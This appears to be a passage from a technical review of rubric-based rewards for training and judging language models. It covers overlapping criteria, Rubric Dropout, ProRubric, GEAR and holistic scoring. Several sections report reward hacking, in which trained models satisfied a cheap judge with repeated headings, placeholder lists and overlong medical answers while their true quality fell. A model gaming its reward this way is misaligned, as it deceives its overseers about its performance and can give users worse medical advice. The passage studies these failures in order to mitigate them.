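A second wording could still be useful if the judge made random mistakes, for the same reason that psychologists repeat questions in a questionnaire. But there was little random error in Yazdani and colleagues' experiments. When the judge, GPT-5.5, scored the same criterion three times, only 1.3% of its verdicts differed from the majority. If the judge misunderstood a criterion the same way every time, a second wording would help only if it happened to clear up the misunderstanding.

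The methods also treat conflicting criteria differently. RRT assumes that better answers are more likely to pass every criterion. In the rubric for a sales email, answers that met the many criteria for extra content would tend to fail the one for brevity. RRT could then only give the brevity criterion a discrimination close to zero, so that criterion would hardly affect the estimated quality. The coding rate would probably keep it because it differs so much in meaning from the others. Yazdani and colleagues limit their method to rubrics with one shared quality, and suggest several quality estimates for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

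### What an optimal number can mean

If the only aim is to reduce noise, one can calculate where to stop. Going from k to k + 1 criteria lowers the variance of the average error by

(1 − r) / (k(k + 1))

of a single criterion's error variance. The gain shrinks quickly, while each judge request costs about as much as the one before. Setting the gain equal to a fixed cost per criterion gives a best number roughly proportional to √(1 − r). An evaluator who would pay for 20 criteria with independent errors should therefore stop at about 14 if the errors correlate at 0.5, and at about 10 if they correlate at 0.75. A cheaper judge justifies a longer list, but cutting the price by half raises the best number by only about 40%.

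This calculation fails when the criteria are parts of the quality rather than just signs of it. Accurate scores on the other parts don't make up for one that the list omits. The due diligence tasks had dozens of separate requirements, and even when the experts' list was available, ten criteria covered fewer than half of them. Ten criteria might still rank two memos correctly, if thorough memos tend to be thorough throughout. But they would be far too few to show a lawyer what a memo has left out.

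Distinctness matters too. In the due diligence pools, 20 criteria covered either 14% or 66% of the experts' requirements, depending on how the researchers chose them. The count alone is therefore a poor target. British officials consider six to twenty criteria typical for human decisions, but that range describes common practice, not an optimum. Adding criteria one at a time and checking what each one changes is more useful. If the evaluator needs a ranking, a new criterion should make the order more accurate on cases with a known answer. If the evaluator needs feedback, it should identify a fault that the existing list misses.

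## Training a model against overlapping criteria

When people use a total only to rank finished answers, overlap can put the wrong answer first. When a developer trains a model on the total, overlap also changes the answers the model writes. A requirement that appears in three criteria adds three times as much to the total as one that appears once, and training moves the model towards whatever adds most.

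Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives one point per criterion. Three criteria all reward clear structure, and one rewards the correct dose. The model's answers are clearly structured half of the time and give the correct dose half of the time, and the same amount of training could raise either rate to 60%. Improving structure would then add 0.3 points to the expected total, while improving dose accuracy would add only 0.1. If the rubric had one criterion for each, either improvement would add 0.1 points.

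GRPO, the training method that compares several answers to the same prompt, can make this worse. If a well-structured answer with the wrong dose scores 3 in total and a disorganized answer with the right dose scores 1, training makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the second less likely.

The pressure to improve structure fades once nearly every answer is well structured, because the three structure points no longer separate one answer from another. If the two improvements don't conflict and the judge scores both correctly, overlap mainly determines which one the model learns first. The harm lasts longer if the improvements do conflict, as when a short answer lacks room for both, or if the model finds an easy way to satisfy the judge without improving its answers.

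### Hiding criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied such shortcuts for satisfying a judge. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science prompts that averaged nearly 30 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each model's answers to new prompts from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

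At first both judges' scores rose. In the largest model's medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving at what the reward is supposed to measure.

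Rubric Dropout removes a random fraction of the criteria from the reward at every step. If mₖ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that the method drops, the reward is

R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. All the answers to a prompt face the same criteria within a step, so their rewards remain comparable. The method always keeps at least three criteria, and evaluation uses the full rubric. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns nothing on the steps that leave it out.

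Repeated criteria undermine this method. If it drops each criterion separately with probability f, a requirement with r copies disappears completely with probability fʳ. At a drop rate of 0.3, all three copies of a requirement disappear only 2.7% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027), or 2.1% if the method drops exactly nine of 30 criteria. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested Block Dropout, which drops similar criteria together, so that the requirement disappears 30% of the time.

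Under both versions, a repeated requirement still earns more points on average. Dropping 30% of the criteria multiplies the expected points for structure and for dose by 0.7, so the ratio stays at three to one. But GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards at each step, so how often each answer scores higher matters more. For the two medical answers, in a longer rubric whose other criteria both answers meet, the chances at a drop rate of 0.3 are as follows.

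| Treatment of the three structure criteria | Structured answer ahead | Answer with correct dose ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 100% | 0% |
| Dropped separately | 84% | 2% |
| Dropped as a block | 70% | 21% |
| Merged into one criterion | 21% | 21% |

In the remaining cases the answers tie. Blocks give the correct dose a real chance of being rewarded, but whenever both requirements are present, the three points for structure still outweigh the one point for the dose. Merging the three copies of the structure criterion, or giving each a third of a point, would remove the double counting.

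### How the blocks work in practice

To find the blocks, Yang and colleagues convert each criterion's text into an embedding and link two criteria if their cosine similarity is at least 0.62. A block contains all the criteria that these links connect, directly or through other criteria. They split very large groups to keep blocks within a size limit. At a threshold of 0.60, blocks often contained criteria that shared only a broad topic. Yang and colleagues didn't tune the threshold on the training results.

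One published rubric grades answers to the question of what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria concern the upper age limit, and one of those requires a separate section with that title. The method correctly puts these three in one block. But it splits two criteria for the same peak age, two to three years, between the first and second blocks, so dropping either block leaves one of them in place. The first block also combines the peak age with a different requirement, to use two medical names for the condition at least twice each.

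The table gives the stronger judge's average score, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600. The last column gives the further gain, in points, from dropping criteria in blocks rather than separately, both at a rate of about 50%.

| Training | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% | Further gain from blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
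| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, except those for the medical 4B model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with each kind of dropout. The two runs with separate dropping scored 26.2 and 23.1, a larger difference than any gain from blocks in the table. The published gain of 2.8 points comes from the later pair of runs. In the earlier pair, blocks did worse by 1.1 points, so the average gain across both pairs is about 0.9 points.

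Even with that correction, dropping criteria in blocks does better in all six comparisons, which would happen only once in 64 tries if blocks made no difference. Blocks therefore probably help a little, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Some of the gain may come from removing more of the reward at each step. Yang and colleagues estimate that nominal 50% dropout removes about 20% of the reward's variance when criteria are dropped separately and 30% when they are dropped in blocks. But dropping more criteria doesn't seem to be enough, since separate dropping at 60% scored 27.7 on the medical prompts, slightly below no dropout.

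In one calculation, when criteria were dropped, blocks cut the surviving correlated signal from 41% to 7%. But that calculation covered only eight prompts and used blocks built from the judge's verdicts, whereas training used blocks built from the wording. It indicates what better blocks might achieve.

Ordinary dropout helped mainly late in training. The largest medical model peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain almost nothing from dropout. But finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The study also doesn't establish how much of the decline came from repeated criteria. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion on thousands of prompts could cause the same decline, even if no rubric repeated a criterion.

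### Rewards for adding, few penalties

A rubric can also push a model in one direction without counting any quality twice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for what an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or whether something unwanted is absent carried only 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%.

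When these changes are multiplied by the weights, the first kind of criterion added about 13.4 points to the reward, and the decline in the second kind took away only 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every criterion of the second kind, it would have lost only another 4.3 points.

This is an imbalance of coverage, which is different from overlap. A rubric could list 20 separate facts and no penalties without repeating anything, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't measure how many of the criteria overlap. The two problems can still have similar effects. If a longer answer is more likely to meet each of the 20 criteria, the rubric rewards length through all of them, as in the generated rubric for a short sales email. Within prompts, answers that met more of the first kind of criteria also tended to be longer and make more factual claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence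 as correlational.

They also compared the trained and untrained models with a panel of three strong judges. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model came from the run with the more accurate of two training judges, so a better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves out important qualities.

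### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the addition itself. In a sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with easy extras. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five dimensions, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where the patient should go. A dimension earns its points only if all of its criteria hold. If qᵢ is 1 when an answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, then

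R = Σₖ Wₖ (product of all qᵢ in dimension k) / Σₖ Wₖ

where Wₖ is the sum of the criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. In practice, the language model rewrites each group as a paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict on it. Every paragraph ends with a condition that voids the whole dimension, such as delaying urgent care.

Whether this removes double counting depends on which dimensions the copies are assigned to. If the three structure criteria and the dose criterion share a dimension, the copies no longer give structure an advantage, because requiring the same condition three times is no stricter than requiring it once. The expected total then rises more when the model improves on the condition it meets less often. Suppose answers have a clear structure 80% of the time and the correct dose 40% of the time, independently. Raising the chance of a correct dose by ten percentage points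 adds 0.32 points to the expected total, while the same improvement in structure adds 0.16.

If structure and dose are in separate dimensions, structure still counts three times as much as dose, because its dimension gets three points and the dose dimension gets one. Counting duplicates only once when adding up Wₖ would correct this, but ProRubric keeps their full weight.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts three times with each of several versions of the reward. They measured coverage with HealthBench's criteria for each case, and appropriateness with doctor-written consensus criteria not used in training. The scores below come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

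| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the original criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training a model on the sum of the criteria raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, this model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text. The ProRubric model wrote 5,300 characters and met both. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered most of ProRubric's gain, so better wording can't explain the whole gain.

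The version with changed weights comes closest to testing the effect of overlap. It gave zero weight to the 11.3% of criteria that the researchers had tagged as duplicates, and appropriateness didn't improve, which suggests that literal repetition wasn't the main cause of the collapse. But the same version also removed formatting criteria, tripled the weight of critical ones and penalised unnecessary tests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the duplicates. It also kept all the criteria that differ in meaning but still reward adding material.

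ProRubric's appropriateness score is still 17 points below the untrained model's, and its answers are about three times as long. The scores for the dimensions themselves are added together, so extra material still raises the total. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, one usually preferred ProRubric's and the other usually preferred the untrained model's.

Requiring many things at once also exposes a weakness in AI judges. In 36% of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the judge had given credit for a criterion with several requirements when only some were met. A lenient judge could make the same mistake with a whole dimension. However, a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each dimension reached 36.3 on appropriateness, almost the same as the strict version, so the all-or-nothing rule may not matter much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes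 only that the better versions all avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores.

### Making one criterion depend on another

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, keep the sum but reduce the credit for a criterion if something it depends on is missing. Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of these dependencies before training. If pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is

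qᵢ = pᵢ × product over all prerequisites j of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ]

The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the sum of the positive weights. λ is the share of a criterion's credit that remains when its prerequisite fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion applies only when the prerequisite is met.

For example, an argument can hardly support a thesis that the essay never states. If the judge gives 0.1 for stating a thesis and 0.9 for supporting it, a strong dependency lowers the second score to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. This corrects the score when the judge gives undeserved credit. But it also means that an essay without a thesis loses most of the points on both criteria, which is the double penalty that overlap causes, although in GEAR it is intentional.

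Linking criteria, as Lv and colleagues do, doesn't remove repeated credit. They instruct the language model not to link criteria just because their content is similar, so copies will often be unlinked and count in full. Linked copies would also keep full credit, because an answer that meets one meets them all. The next table applies each rule to the medical example, in points.

| Rule | Structure only | Correct dose only | Both |
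|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| ProRubric, separate dimensions | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| ProRubric, one dimension | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GEAR, copies linked or not | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GEAR, structure strongly depends on the dose | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
| One criterion for each quality | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the fifth row, GEAR reverses the order of the first two answers because someone has judged that good structure is worth little if the dose is wrong. That judgement is about preference independence, and the three copies still count three times in an answer that gets the dose right.

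Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks, again with three runs each. Average scores were higher with GEAR than with a plain sum: 72.6 against 66.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 73.9 against 66.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing all credit whenever a prerequisite failed scored lower than the plain sum, at 64.0 and 64.1 respectively, probably because one mistaken verdict could remove valid credit elsewhere.

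On the medical tasks, links between criteria raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only when they were the right ones. The model scored 56.7 with a plain sum, 55.8 with randomly rearranged links and 62.9 with the real links. Writing each condition into the text of the dependent criterion, then adding up the scores as usual, produced about half of the average gain across both models and all three tasks.

GEAR also reduces a criterion's credit even when the judge considers both the criterion and its prerequisite met. Such criteria kept only 27% of their credit on average, or 65% in a separate set of cases that people had labelled. Part of the gain could come from giving basic requirements more weight than the refinements that depend on them. The comparison with random links doesn't rule this out, because those links no longer connect refinements to the basics.

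### Adding up or judging the whole

A developer can give the judge all the criteria and ask for one score instead of correcting the sum for overlap. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion and a formula adds up the weighted verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and rates the answer from 1 to 10. They found that implicit aggregation worked better overall, but note that explicit aggregation is easier to interpret.

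A medical example from Gunjal and colleagues shows how overlap can distort the explicit version. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. One criterion requires applying the formula, and another requires showing the steps of that calculation. With the weights they used for training, these two criteria together carry 32% of the total, while the criterion for recommending the safe dose carries 19%. Two more criteria, which together carry 30%, both concern the danger of correcting too quickly.

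A judge that reads the whole list could detect that the calculation appears twice and give less credit for the repetition, much as readers of a business scorecard seem to discount measures under the same heading. But the instructions don't require this. Under them, the judge considers all the criteria together and gives a lower score to an answer that violates several, so it could just as well count the same fault twice.

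In medicine, the overall score worked better than adding up the same criteria. In the table of medical results, appropriateness was 36.7 with the overall score and 26.0 with the sum, and coverage was 2.8 points higher with the overall score. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 47.6 with an overall score, 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the sum. In science, where appropriateness was measured differently, an overall score beat the sum by only 0.5 to 3.2 points, depending on the training run. ProRubric's average advantage there was 7.5 points.

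The criteria are still useful. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models on HealthBench prompts, an overall score based on a rubric produced a result of 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for an overall score without a rubric.

Neither study shows that an overall score removes double counting. A developer could test this by adding a second version of a criterion to the list and measuring how much the scores of the same answers change. A plain sum would change by a known amount, while a judge that recognised the repetition would give the same scores as before. A judge that gives only an overall score has no stated weights to inspect, so without such a test the developer can't tell how much each requirement counts.
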